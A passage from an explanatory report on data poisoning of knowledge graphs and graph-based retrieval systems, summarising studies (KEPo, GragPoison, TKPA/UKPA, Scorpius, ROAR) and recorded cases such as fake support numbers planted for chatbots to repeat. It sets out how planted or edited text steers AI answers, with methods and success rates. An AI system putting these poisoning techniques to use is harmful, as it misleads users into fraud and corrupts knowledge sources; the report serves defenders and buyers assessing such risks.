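He compared the two approaches on a single LightRAG system holding UK building regulations, using 150 questions and five planted passages for each. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false value and left out the correct one. Plain text poisoning succeeded on 33 questions and an attack modelled on GragPoison on 22, although He had predicted the reverse. The system retrieved the planted text in every plain text attack, even when there was only one passage, so low ranking can't explain why most of those attacks failed. Retrieval was probably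 so easy because LightRAG searches the original passages. For anyone assessing such a product, it matters whether the model receives only the graph or the source text as well.

### Presenting the falsehood as news

KEPo, short for Knowledge Evolution Poison, presents a false fact as an update to a true one. A bare statement that Tarnbeck's number is 0977 contradicts the rest of the graph, but a statement that Tarnbeck changed its number last month doesn't, because the old number can be right for last year and the new one for today. The attacker starts from a true fact, invents a sequence of events leading from it to the false one, and gives the false one a later date. The attacker also invents some earlier history, so that the true fact becomes a stage in a longer story. Because the story mentions the true fact, its triples connect to the genuine community and rank alongside it.

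Chen and colleagues justify the method with a measure called conditional perplexity. Perplexity expresses how hard a language model finds a text to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each word was as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The conditional version measures the same thing after the model has been given some other text:

`C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)`

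Here X is what the graph already holds, Y is the new text, p(Y | X) is the probability that the model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose that a false sentence of ten words has a perplexity of 100 because it clashes with what came before. The attacker puts a ten-word lead-in before it, with a perplexity of 20. The false sentence is less surprising after the lead-in, and its perplexity falls to 4. Together, the two sentences have a perplexity of the square root of 20 × 4, or about 9. Chen and colleagues argue that text with a low perplexity fits in with existing knowledge, so the model gives it more weight.

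I'd be wrong to treat this as a proof, and so would a buyer.

The calculation assumes that the false sentence is nearly certain to follow the lead-in. This can't be true of a phone number, because no story makes the digits easy to guess. Adding any predictable text also lowers the average perplexity. GraphRAG ranks by relevance, connections and community size, and doesn't calculate perplexity.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are better evidence. They used MuSiQue and two datasets from a GraphRAG benchmark, one on stories and one on medicine, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the false claim. These are the average success rates.

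| System | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2, another graph-based system | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

Much of the gain comes from the invented history. KEPo succeeded 63.3% of the time on the story questions with LightRAG's local search. The rate fell to 46.5% without the steps from the true fact to the false one, and to 36.6% without the earlier history as well. With GraphRAG, linking the planted texts for several questions together raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

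The study tested three defences: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious commands. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than 0.6 points. The last two target hidden instructions, which KEPo doesn't use, so the test was easy for the attacker. A more relevant check would be to look for the supposed change on the official source, in this case Tarnbeck's contact page.

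He tried something similar with invented notices of amendments to the building regulations. In a small test of three cases, all 18 answers repeated the notice. The answers often still gave the correct value, so a test that checked only the value would have passed them.

### Changing a few words that are already there

GragPoison and KEPo both add text, whereas *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that edit existing text, as someone might on Wikipedia. It tests two such attacks on graphs that GraphRAG built from single long documents, with 20 to 30 questions per document.

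The targeted attack, TKPA, aims to change the answers to chosen questions. It selects a community in which the subject of the question is central and the summary is short, because a small edit there changes a large part of what the model will receive. A language model then rewrites the few passages that matter most. The attack succeeded 55.8% of the time with one passage rewritten, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three. Further edits hardly helped.

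The highest success rate was 93.1%, on the text of *The Little Prince*. The paper describes this as changing 48 words out of 94,496, but 48 was the smallest edit, and the average was 155. The total also looks too high, since the book has fewer than 20,000 words in English. If 94,496 is a count of characters, the smallest edit changed about 0.3% of the words instead of 0.05%, which is still very little. On two Wikipedia articles, about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble, the success rates were 89.5% and 91.2%.

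Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the finished graph, yet their method depends on knowing which entities are central in it. An attacker would have to build a similar graph from the same documents and hope that it matched. This is feasible when the graph comes from one public article but much harder when a supplier builds it from thousands of sources. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they thought it required access to the database.

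The universal attack, UKPA, changes pronouns, names and other expressions that show when two sentences are about the same thing. It doesn't insert a particular falsehood, and each sentence still reads well and may even be true. But if one passage calls a company "Tarnbeck Pumps" and another now says "the northern supplier", the software may create two entities and divide the company's facts between them.

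Changing 60 of the 134,072 words (by the paper's count) in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War cut the accuracy of GraphRAG's answers from 95% to 50%, and of LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. Swapping words for synonyms without regard to these links left both systems at 85%, so the damage came mainly from the choice of words. The test had so few questions that each answer moves the result by several points, but that is too little to explain a drop of 45 points.

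An auditor who compared only the total numbers of entities and relations would have seen nothing unusual. GraphRAG's version of the graph went from 347 entities to 327 and from 379 relations to 390, but only 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original relations remained.

The study tested a filter for unpredictable text, a language model asked to spot tampering, and, for the universal attack, a comparison of meaning before and after the edit. The best method found 12% of the altered passages. All three examine only the text, not the graph built from it. A supplier that keeps earlier copies can at least see which words changed and compare the triples from the two versions.

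### Filling a gap

An attacker's job is easier when there is no true fact to displace. Suppose Tarnbeck has an out-of-hours line but has never published the number. If a single page gives a false number, fusion has nothing to compare it with, and the graph gains what looks like a useful new fact.

Researchers call such a gap a data void. In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied how two sides might compete to fill one. They used part of FB15k-237, a public test graph, and software that scores how likely a missing triple is to be true, given the triples around it. They define a void as a case where both competing claims have low scores.

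The researchers made four voids by removing facts. In one of them, the competing claims were that Ben Affleck directed *Argo* and that he directed *The Town*. They arbitrarily labelled one claim as disinformation and deleted both claims, along with the facts that had most helped the software predict them. *Argo* fell from second to tenth place among the software's suggestions, and *The Town* from first to about hundredth. Two simulated players then put the supporting facts back one at a time, each trying to raise its own claim's rank. Each player had 19 to 23 facts to use, depending on the void.

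Players that began with their most useful facts generally did better than those that chose at random. But the facts available to each side mattered more than the order in which it used them. In two of the four voids, the defending side had weaker facts and could barely overtake its opponent whatever strategy it used.

The players in this contest competed by writing genuine facts straight into the graph, so the results don't show how often invented facts from web pages would succeed. The only defence tested was adding facts in reply. For Tarnbeck, the sensible precaution is to publish the out-of-hours number on its own site before anyone else supplies one.

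### Adding, replacing and breaking links

The attacks are better compared by what they do to the true fact than by their success rates. The studies measured success so differently that the rates don't show which kind of attack is the most dangerous. For example, PoisonedRAG's success rate against Microsoft's GraphRAG averaged about 70% in Wen and colleagues' tests and 11% or 40% in Chen and colleagues', depending on the type of search.

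| Change | What happens to the true fact | What a checker might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rival fact | It stays in the graph beside the false one | Two values where there should be one, or a recent change that the official source doesn't mention |
| Adding a fact where there was none | There was no true fact in the graph | A value with only one source |
| Replacing a fact on an existing page | It disappears from that page but may remain on others | A value that differs from the one in the previous copy |
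| Breaking links between names | It stays, but under a separate entity | New duplicates, or familiar facts missing from a record |

Adding false text needs the least access, since any page the crawler visits will do. Replacing text requires control of a page that the supplier already uses, but it also removes a source that would have contradicted the false value. The Drainlist fraud used replacement, although three other sources still give the right phone number. Breaking links would suit someone who wanted Tarnbeck to disappear from the chatbot's answers, but it would do little for the Drainlist fraudster, who wants people to call a particular number.

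### Small graphs and commercial ones

All of these experiments used small graphs. Wen and colleagues' graphs had between 104 and 436 entities before the attack, and Liang and colleagues' three purpose-built sets had between 2,295 and 2,744. The graph of building regulations in He's study had 12,113 entities, and Diffbot advertises roughly 800,000 times as many.

Poisoning may be harder in a larger collection. In a repeat of the PoisonedRAG experiment, the attack reportedly succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. But only a handful of pages cover a company like Tarnbeck, however large the graph is, so a few planted pages could make up as large a share of the material on Tarnbeck as they did in the experiment.

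The difference in design probably matters more than the difference in size. When the retailer's chatbot requests the phone number of company 4471, the supplier returns the stored field without ranking communities or weighing how well connected the number is, so the supporting facts that helped GragPoison may be useless there. The attack's success depends on whether linking attaches the false number to the right company and whether fusion keeps it. None of these studies tested those two steps in a commercial graph. Their results apply more directly to a customer who runs GraphRAG on crawled pages, where a language model extracts the facts and no separate step resolves conflicting values.

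## How a few false facts change what is inferred from a graph

When the retailer's chatbot looks up Tarnbeck's phone number, it reads one stored triple, and a false number makes only that answer wrong. Many systems also use a graph to infer facts that it doesn't contain. Drug researchers, for example, look for existing drugs that might treat a disease that has no treatment. According to *Bridging data and discovery*, a 2026 survey, a model called TxGNN makes such predictions for more than 17,000 diseases after training on a large medical graph. Each prediction draws on many triples. A false triple can therefore change a prediction about a drug and a disease that aren't in it, and a researcher who checks the stored facts about both may find nothing wrong.

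### Graph embeddings and a worked example

Much of this inference relies on graph embeddings, which give every entity and every relation a list of numbers. In TransE, an early and simple method, an entity's numbers are a position and a relation's numbers are a movement. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), built it on one rule for true triples:

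`subject + relation ≈ object`

A triple's score is the distance between the two sides, and a shorter distance means a more plausible triple. To complete (Tarnbeck Pumps, repaired by, ?), the software starts at Tarnbeck's position, makes the "repaired by" movement, and ranks every entity by its distance from the resulting point.

Training starts from random positions. For each stored triple, the software makes a false one by swapping the subject or the object for a random entity. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the total of this quantity over all such pairs:

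`max(0, margin + distance of stored triple − distance of false triple)`

TransE's training loss for a pair of triples is zero once the stored triple scores better than the false one by the chosen margin. TransE treats every stored triple as true, including any that an attacker has planted. Its predictions are often wrong even on clean data. In a test on 14,951 entities from Freebase, a former public knowledge graph, it ranked the right entity in the top ten 47.1% of the time.

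Suppose the retailer wants its chatbot to name a firm that repairs Tarnbeck's pumps, but the graph has no triple that gives this information. The two candidates are Aldway Repairs at (5, 1) and Corran Services at (5, 4), and "repaired by" is the movement (4, 0). Tarnbeck's position depends on the triples that mention it. Each triple would put the company at the object's position minus the relation's movement.

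| Triple | Relation | Object | Position for Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Tarnbeck Pumps, makes, drainage pumps) | (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (Tarnbeck Pumps, based in, Hull) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| False: (Tarnbeck Pumps, subsidiary of, Velmar Group) | (1, 0) | (2, 7) | (1, 7) |

With only the two true triples, Tarnbeck is at (1, 1). The "repaired by" movement leads from there to (5, 1), where Aldway is, and Corran is 3 units away. Then someone adds the false triple, which mentions neither firm and isn't about repairs. If everything else stays fixed and the software minimizes the squared distances, Tarnbeck moves to the average of the three positions, (1, 3). The same movement now leads to (5, 3), which is 2 units from Aldway and 1 from Corran, so the chatbot recommends Corran.

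Tarnbeck moved so far because the graph contained so few triples about it. With four true triples pointing to (1, 1), the false one would have moved it only to (1, 2.2), and Aldway would still have come first. A real model uses dozens of dimensions and moves all the positions at once, so nobody could trace the change by hand. Even if the false triple is deleted, Tarnbeck stays at (1, 3) until the supplier retrains the model.

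### The first attacks on embeddings

*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of such attacks. The attacker tries to make a chosen fact look less plausible by adding or deleting a few triples. The attacker calculates which way to push the subject's position, scores every possible change by how far it would move the subject that way, and makes the highest-scoring changes.

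The team tested this on 100 facts from each of two public graphs, FB15k (from Freebase) and WN18 (from WordNet, a database of word meanings). Deletion did the most damage. In WN18, deleting one well-chosen triple per fact cut the share of correct answers that TransE ranked in its top ten from 70% to 26%. With RESCAL, another embedding method, the share fell from 72% to 5%. Adding six triples per fact had less effect, lowering TransE's share to 53%. The effects were smaller in FB15k, where more triples constrain each entity's embedding.

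Zhang and colleagues also tried an indirect attack, which changes only triples about the subject's neighbours. If Tarnbeck moves, a small dealer whose only recorded link is to Tarnbeck will move too. Someone checking the dealer's own record would find nothing changed, and the number of triples to check grows very quickly with each further step through the graph. But the measured effects were small. Five indirect deletions per fact in WN18 lowered TransE's score from 70% to 68%, while random deletions raised it to 74%. Differences of that size could easily be chance, so the experiment is better evidence that indirect attacks are hard to trace than that they work.

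### One false abstract among 3.8 million

An attacker needs a good deal of access to edit the graph directly. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines what an attacker could do just by publishing a paper. The attacker wants a particular drug to rank higher as a treatment for a disease, perhaps to sell more of it, and uploads a false paper to a preprint server, where papers appear without peer review.

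The researchers built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, a database of medical literature. They first tested the ranking of drugs and the extraction of links from text separately. Adding one false link between a drug and a disease directly to the graph raised the share of drugs ranked in the top ten for the disease from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first from 0.3% to 48.2%. To test extraction, they took 2,000 unconnected pairs of drugs and diseases and swapped each pair's names into a real abstract. Each of four extraction programs then found a link for at least 30% of the pairs.

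Their full system, Scorpius, works in three steps:

1. It looks for a missing link that would help the drug and still look plausible. This need not be the link between the drug and the disease, which a filter might catch.
2. ChatGPT writes an abstract around a sentence that states the link.
3. BioBART, a smaller model trained on biomedical text, rewrites the abstract so that the extraction software will find the link and the text looks less like ChatGPT's.

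The researchers then added the abstract to the real ones and rebuilt the graph. Their main test paired each of the 80 drugs that Medline mentions most often with five random diseases. For 71.3% of the pairs, adding one abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The graph's builder settles disagreements about a link by majority vote among the papers, which doesn't help when only one paper connects the drug and the disease. Raising a drug's rank for all diseases at once was much harder.

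Yang and colleagues tested two defences. One filters out links that look implausible given the rest of the graph, at a low, medium or high setting. Scorpius still raised the rankings substantially at the low and medium settings. The high setting weakened the attack but also removed many true links, which made the graph's predictions worse. The paper's summary doesn't give the setting for the 71.3% figure, so it may not hold against a strict filter. The other defence had GPT-4 read the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false ones passed even a strict version. Human readers couldn't easily tell them from genuine abstracts either.

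The researchers built the main graph from Medline, which they treat as their peer-reviewed source, and placed the false abstract directly among the others. But a real attacker would have to get the paper past reviewers or find a graph that includes preprints, as many do according to the researchers. The study also used only abstracts and ignored publication dates, although a new topic such as COVID-19 in 2020 may be an easier target.

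### Questions that depend on several facts

Some systems answer questions by combining triples. A security analyst might ask how to stop malware that targets a certain program and floods websites with traffic. The system first identifies the malware, then finds a remedy. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, developed ROAR, an attack on such systems. It adds false triples near something the targeted questions have in common, such as Google Chrome or a sore throat, and steers all of those questions to one answer. The attacker can also plant misleading clues, for example by giving malware an extra behaviour that the analyst will include in the question.

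The security graph had about 178,000 entities and the medical graph about 85,000. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the top five.

| Question | Before the attack | False triples only | False triples and misleading clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software vulnerability is this? | 5% | 55% | 71% |
| How can it be fixed? | 4% | 59% | 72% |
| What is the diagnosis? | 2% | 37% | 52% |
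| What is the treatment? | 10% | 86% | 97% |

Accuracy on other questions hardly changed, so routine tests of the system would probably miss the attack. The 97% is less alarming than it looks because the attacker's answer in that test was throat lozenges, for questions about illnesses with a sore throat, and each row is based mainly on one such choice. Adding more conditions to a question weakened the attack, because the answer then had to fit more true triples.

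Language models that answer from a graph have a similar weakness. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four systems that retrieve triples or chains of triples and pass them to a model. One test question was which language is spoken in the country that had appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. The true chain runs from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. The attacker adds triples such as (Chile, languages spoken, Italian), so that a chain of the same shape ends at a wrong answer. For each question, the attacker added up to 20 false triples to a section of Freebase that contained about 4,200 triples on average.

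At least one of the false triples reached the model for over 90% of the attacked questions. RoG uses a language model trained on the graph, and its share of exactly right answers fell from 45.8% to 8.9% on the simpler of two question sets. But many questions have several right answers, and RoG often listed false answers alongside true ones. It still gave at least one right answer to 75.6% of the questions, down from 85.9%. The attacker's answer came first for 42.8% of the questions with RoG and for 14% to 19% with the other three systems. RoG may have done worst partly because the attacker used RoG's own model to work out which chains to imitate.

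Zhao and colleagues conclude that models trained on a graph are more accurate but also more sensitive to false triples. Their figures support this only weakly. When they swapped other models into RoG, its own model lost the most accuracy, but it had started with the highest accuracy and still finished slightly ahead of GPT-4 on the main measure.

Missing triples can also break a chain. In *LoSA*, Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that turns each question into an exact database query without using embeddings. They deleted up to seven triples around the right answer. The system then gave a different, wrong answer to 33.3% of 208 questions when it used DBpedia, and to 11.4% when it used Wikidata, which has more redundant information. The failure rates were about 70% and 60% when questions that got no answer were included. Most of the failures involved comparing or combining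 facts. An extraction fault that lost the same triples would do the same harm.

### Errors spread across the whole graph

An attacker may also want to make a graph's predictions worse overall, rather than target any one of them. In *When Confidence Turns Against You* (2026), Memariani, Sharma and colleagues replaced 2%, 4% or 6% of the triples in five public graphs and retrained eight embedding models on the results. They sorted the triples into ten groups by a model's plausibility score and damaged one group at a time, replacing part of each chosen triple with something random. To measure accuracy, they averaged one divided by the rank of the right answer, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25.

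On FB15k-237, a cleaned-up version of FB15k, replacing a selected 6% of the triples lowered accuracy by 4.9% to 12.4%, depending on the model, while replacing triples at random lowered it by 4.4% to 9.3%. The largest drop in the study was 44.5%, for a model called DualE on a sparse graph of word meanings, but random replacement alone lowered that model's accuracy by 30.9%. In dense graphs, the most damaging triples to replace tended to have medium to high scores. The highest-scoring ones often had so much support from other triples that losing them mattered less. In sparse graphs, low-scoring triples often mattered more, since each could be one of the few facts about its entity.

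The comparison overstates the attack's advantage over random changes, because the attack's reported figure is the worst of ten groups, while the random figure was not selected this way. The scale is also unrealistic for a large graph, since changing 2% of the 8 billion triples in the Wikidata copy that OpenLink released would take about 160 million edits. The random results may be more useful to a buyer, because a careless supplier's graph could easily contain that many accidental errors. With random errors in 2% of the triples, accuracy fell by 0.1% to 6.2%.

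### What each attacker needs

The studies differ most in how much they assume about the attacker.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The whole graph and the trained embeddings | Adds or deletes triples |
| Xi and colleagues | 50% of the medical graph or 70% of the security graph, and the general type of model | Adds triples, and may plant misleading clues |
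| Zhao and colleagues | The whole graph, but neither the system's workings nor the right answers | Adds triples |
| Pokharel and colleagues | The graph, and the answers that the system gives | Deletes triples |
| Memariani and colleagues | The plausibility scores of stored triples | Replaces triples |
| Yang and colleagues | The graph and its embeddings, to choose the best link | Publishes one abstract |

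Attackers can often learn a graph's contents easily, because many graphs are public or built from public sources. ROAR stopped working well only when the attacker's copy contained less than about 30% of the medical graph or 50% of the security graph. Guessing the wrong type of model weakened the attack more. When the attack used only false triples, a wrong guess reduced its gain on vulnerability questions from 50 percentage points to 14.

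Changing the graph is the harder part. Unless the graph is openly edited, like Wikidata, an outsider has to change it through a published page. Of these six studies, only Yang and colleagues' began with a document. The attacker in that study needs the embeddings to choose a discreet link, but may not need them if there is no filtering. The single link that put 64.3% of drugs in the top ten connected the drug to the disease, and anyone can write a paper claiming such a connection.

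### How far curated sources and filters help

Yang and colleagues compared two graphs of equal size, one from Medline and one from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. The preprint graph was easier to poison at all three filter settings when the attacker focused on one disease. Larger graphs with more kinds of entity were harder to poison, while rare and new drugs were easier targets than common ones. Restricting a feed to reviewed sources therefore gives some protection, but it helps least with entities that few papers cover, which are often the reason for using inference.

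Filters that remove poorly fitting triples can also make the system less accurate. When Xi and colleagues removed the worst-fitting 30% of triples instead of 10%, the success of ROAR using false triples alone fell by 23 percentage points on vulnerability questions. But removing 30% also cut the system's normal accuracy on those questions from 100% to 72%, and on diagnoses from 87% to 67%. Such filters may remove true discoveries that fit badly with what the graph already contains, and may miss the false links Scorpius picks, partly because they fit well.

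A supplier would lose less by using the filter to choose which triples a person reviews. Ten per cent of the security graph is about 100,000 triples, far too many to read, so the supplier would have to limit the review to triples that are new since the last build and come from a single source. Requiring a second, independent paper before using a link for inference would have stopped the one-abstract attack. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it would also hold back every genuine finding that only one team has published so far.

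## Recorded cases of false public data reaching AI answers

Fraudsters mostly use a simpler method than the elaborate attacks researchers have tried on their own graphs. They publish a false page, which a chatbot finds in a live web search and repeats to the user. The text doesn't have to get through entity linking or fusion. Recorded cases of a false fact entering a stored knowledge graph are older and fewer, and the best-known ones began with vandalism on Wikipedia.

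Much of the recent evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these frauds. Their findings may well be right, but the companies have a reason to include doubtful cases, so it matters what each one counted.

### Fake customer-service numbers

The recorded case closest to the Tarnbeck fraud is Dark Sourcery, a campaign that three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, made public in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted customers of 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. People who asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews how to contact one of these companies could get the number of a fake call centre. The call centre sounded professional and offered to help with ordinary requests, but charged far more than the real company.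 *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, reports that some callers also risked losing their passwords.

The attackers posted their text on other people's sites, including Instagram, Medium, GitHub Pages, YouTube video descriptions, and government and university sites. They relied especially on PDF files. The pages dealt with emergencies such as a cancelled flight or a blocked bank account, so that readers would call at once instead of checking the company's own site. Some phone numbers contained emojis and unusual characters, which helped the numbers get past filters but left them readable to AI systems. A supplier that strips such characters from phone numbers should flag the page first, since few honest companies use emojis in them.

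To measure the campaign, the researchers built software that examined the three systems' answers to English-language questions and the sources behind them. The software recorded an attack only if an answer contained a wrong contact detail and relied on a source that someone had apparently created to spread it. This definition usefully excludes numbers that a model made up. The team found tens of thousands of malicious pages, but the same question often produced a false number on one attempt and not on the next. The figure of 374 is a count of brands, so it doesn't measure how often a Delta customer would have got a fake number.

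OpenAI closed the researchers' report because the results were "not reproducible", and Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI's reason is weak, because a false number that appears in one answer out of twenty can still reach many people when millions are asking. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said that nobody had broken into their systems and that the problem wasn't theirs to fix. Lasker told Globes that his team was working to close this gap, which suggests that it may have a product to sell.

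Aurascape (2025), an AI security company, had already reported in December of that year that scammers were planting false airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube and Yelp. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that Perplexity and AI Overviews gave out such numbers, and that con artists had been targeting Google Search the same way for years. The two reports are more than nine months apart and describe many of the same kinds of site, so scammers kept using the method after it was first exposed. Lasker's team also found that archived copies, such as those on archive.org, continued to supply the false numbers after the original pages were removed.

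A chatbot can also confirm a scammer's phone number when no planted text is involved. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a supposed Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot wrongly said that it was and that Meta listed it. Willison calls the answer a "total hallucination". Investigators should look for the source of such an answer before concluding that someone poisoned the data.

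### Fake shops and login pages

Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tested how often chatbots send shoppers to dubious sites. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their goods and which regional websites they had. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

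Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that Podqi collected 6,795 AI answers and found a risky shop in about 9% of them. Of those answers, 57% recommended the shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. So about 5% of all the answers recommended a risky shop.

Podqi's definition of a risky site was also broad, covering shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains. An abandoned domain does no harm until somebody buys it, but a chatbot's recommendation gives fraudsters a good reason to buy it. Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery, at 16%. In some of these cases, the chatbot invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that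 its goods were genuine. The test therefore gives a fairly good measure of the danger to shoppers, but not of how often planted pages caused it.

Risky links appeared about twice as often for smaller brands as for well-known ones, so a company like Tarnbeck would be more exposed. The overall share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of the test, both in September. The chatbots' developers may have fixed something, or some of the sites may have gone offline, but two rounds a few weeks apart aren't enough to tell which. Podqi wrote the questions itself, and nobody knows how many real shoppers followed such links or lost money.

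Netcraft, which sells services that detect and remove fraudulent sites, used a stricter definition. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, it asked four chatbots how to log in to large banks and shops. Only 1.7% of the answers, or about 49 out of 2,905, contained a malicious link. In one of them, Microsoft's Copilot gave a fake Wells Fargo login page as its first link.

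| Test | Systems | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2025 | AI assistants that did not browse the web | Any site that the brand didn't control | 34% of sites |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Links to malicious sites | 1.7% of answers |
| Podqi, September 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity | Fake shops, suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains, even with a warning | About 9% of answers |

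Netcraft's two tests measured different things, so the table does not show a fall from 34% to 1.7% followed by a rise. In 2025 the main danger was that a model would invent a web address and a fraudster would then register it. In 2026 the chatbots found sites that fraudsters already ran. Netcraft attributes the change to live web search, which requires the software to assess unfamiliar pages as it answers.

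Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found another group of fake shops in June 2026. Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that ChatGPT linked to copies of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The copies offered discounts of up to 80% and stole customers' payment details. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately poisoned the data that ChatGPT uses. A cloned shop could also turn up in a web search simply because it looks like the original.

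### A hot-dog champion and an invented brand

Journalists and marketers have also planted false facts themselves, which makes it easier to trace how a claim gets from a web page into an AI answer. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten seven and a half at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, this took about 20 minutes. Within 24 hours, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the page almost word for word. ChatGPT had also repeated its claims, but Anthropic's Claude had not.

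Germain's hot-dog-eating title did not last. When Gizmodo later asked Google the same question, the AI Overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, then, when pressed for real information, dismissed Germain's claim as coming from a single misleading or humorous source. By then Germain's own report had made the hoax famous, so a lie that drew less attention might have survived much longer.

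Germain had also chosen a subject that nobody else had written about. His experiment shows how quickly a chatbot can fill a data void, but it gives little evidence of how hard it would be to displace a fact that many pages support. His other examples matter more because people might act on them. AI answers repeated a cannabis company's claim that its gummies had no side effects, and drew on companies' own press releases to name the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey.

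*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by Ahrefs, which sells software to marketers. Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official page of questions and answers, and planted conflicting stories on a blog, Reddit and Medium. ChatGPT cited the official page in most of its answers. Copilot blended the false stories into one confident account. Claude never repeated a false story, but only because it kept answering that the brand didn't exist, which would be unhelpful to the customers of a real new company.

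Publishing the right number on its own website therefore helps Tarnbeck with only some systems. An operator could find out which kind of system it has by running the same sort of test on a private copy of its data, without putting anything false on the public web.

### Optimizing pages for AI answers

Both fraudsters and legitimate businesses now write pages so that AI systems will choose and cite them. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting pages to rank high in search results. A business can legitimately use GEO to publicize its correct phone number, but the same techniques work for a false one, and they seem to get past defences that stop older forms of manipulation. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-engine manipulation, while techniques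 designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated text reached the answers.

Companies often publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. Google's AI Overviews now cite these lists less often. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a search consultant's analysis, which also found that 83% of AI answers citing such a list left out the brand that wrote it. An AI system can thus use a page without accepting its main claim, much as the graph systems in the laboratory often retrieved a planted fact and then ignored it. Counting how often a dubious page is cited will therefore overstate its influence on the answers.

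Google's spam policies now also forbid attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper that shows why such a rule is hard to enforce at the source. *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended its guidelines to a new category of spam in content that users post on other people's sites. Dark Sourcery depended heavily on such content. The rules protect only Google's own results, so a graph supplier with its own crawler gets no benefit from them.

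### Jokes and organized poisoning on Reddit

Reddit matters to AI search because its discussions are public, cover almost every topic and often sound like first-hand advice. In July 2023, *World of Warcraft* players on Reddit suspected that a gaming site was automatically turning their posts into articles, so they wrote excitedly about Glorbo, a new feature they had made up. The site published an article about it.

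In October 2024, Londoners who were tired of tourists crowding their favourite restaurants filled a Reddit forum with praise for Angus Steakhouse, a chain that few of them would choose. Ars Technica, a technology news site, found that one of these threads had reached the top of Google's results for the best steak sandwich in London. Google showed no AI Overview for that search at the time, so the praise had affected search results but not yet an AI answer.

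Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026 and has a forum on Reddit, aims to damage AI models. Its organizers ask website owners to feed AI crawlers computer code with subtle mistakes in it. This threatens a graph supplier less than a developer of coding models, because faulty code contains few statements about companies or people. But the campaign shows that some people will poison public data without hope of profit, and a supplier that considers only fraud would overlook them.

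Intent is hard to judge from the text alone. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. AI Overviews didn't exist when he posted it, so he almost certainly wasn't trying to poison its answers.

### The Pravda network

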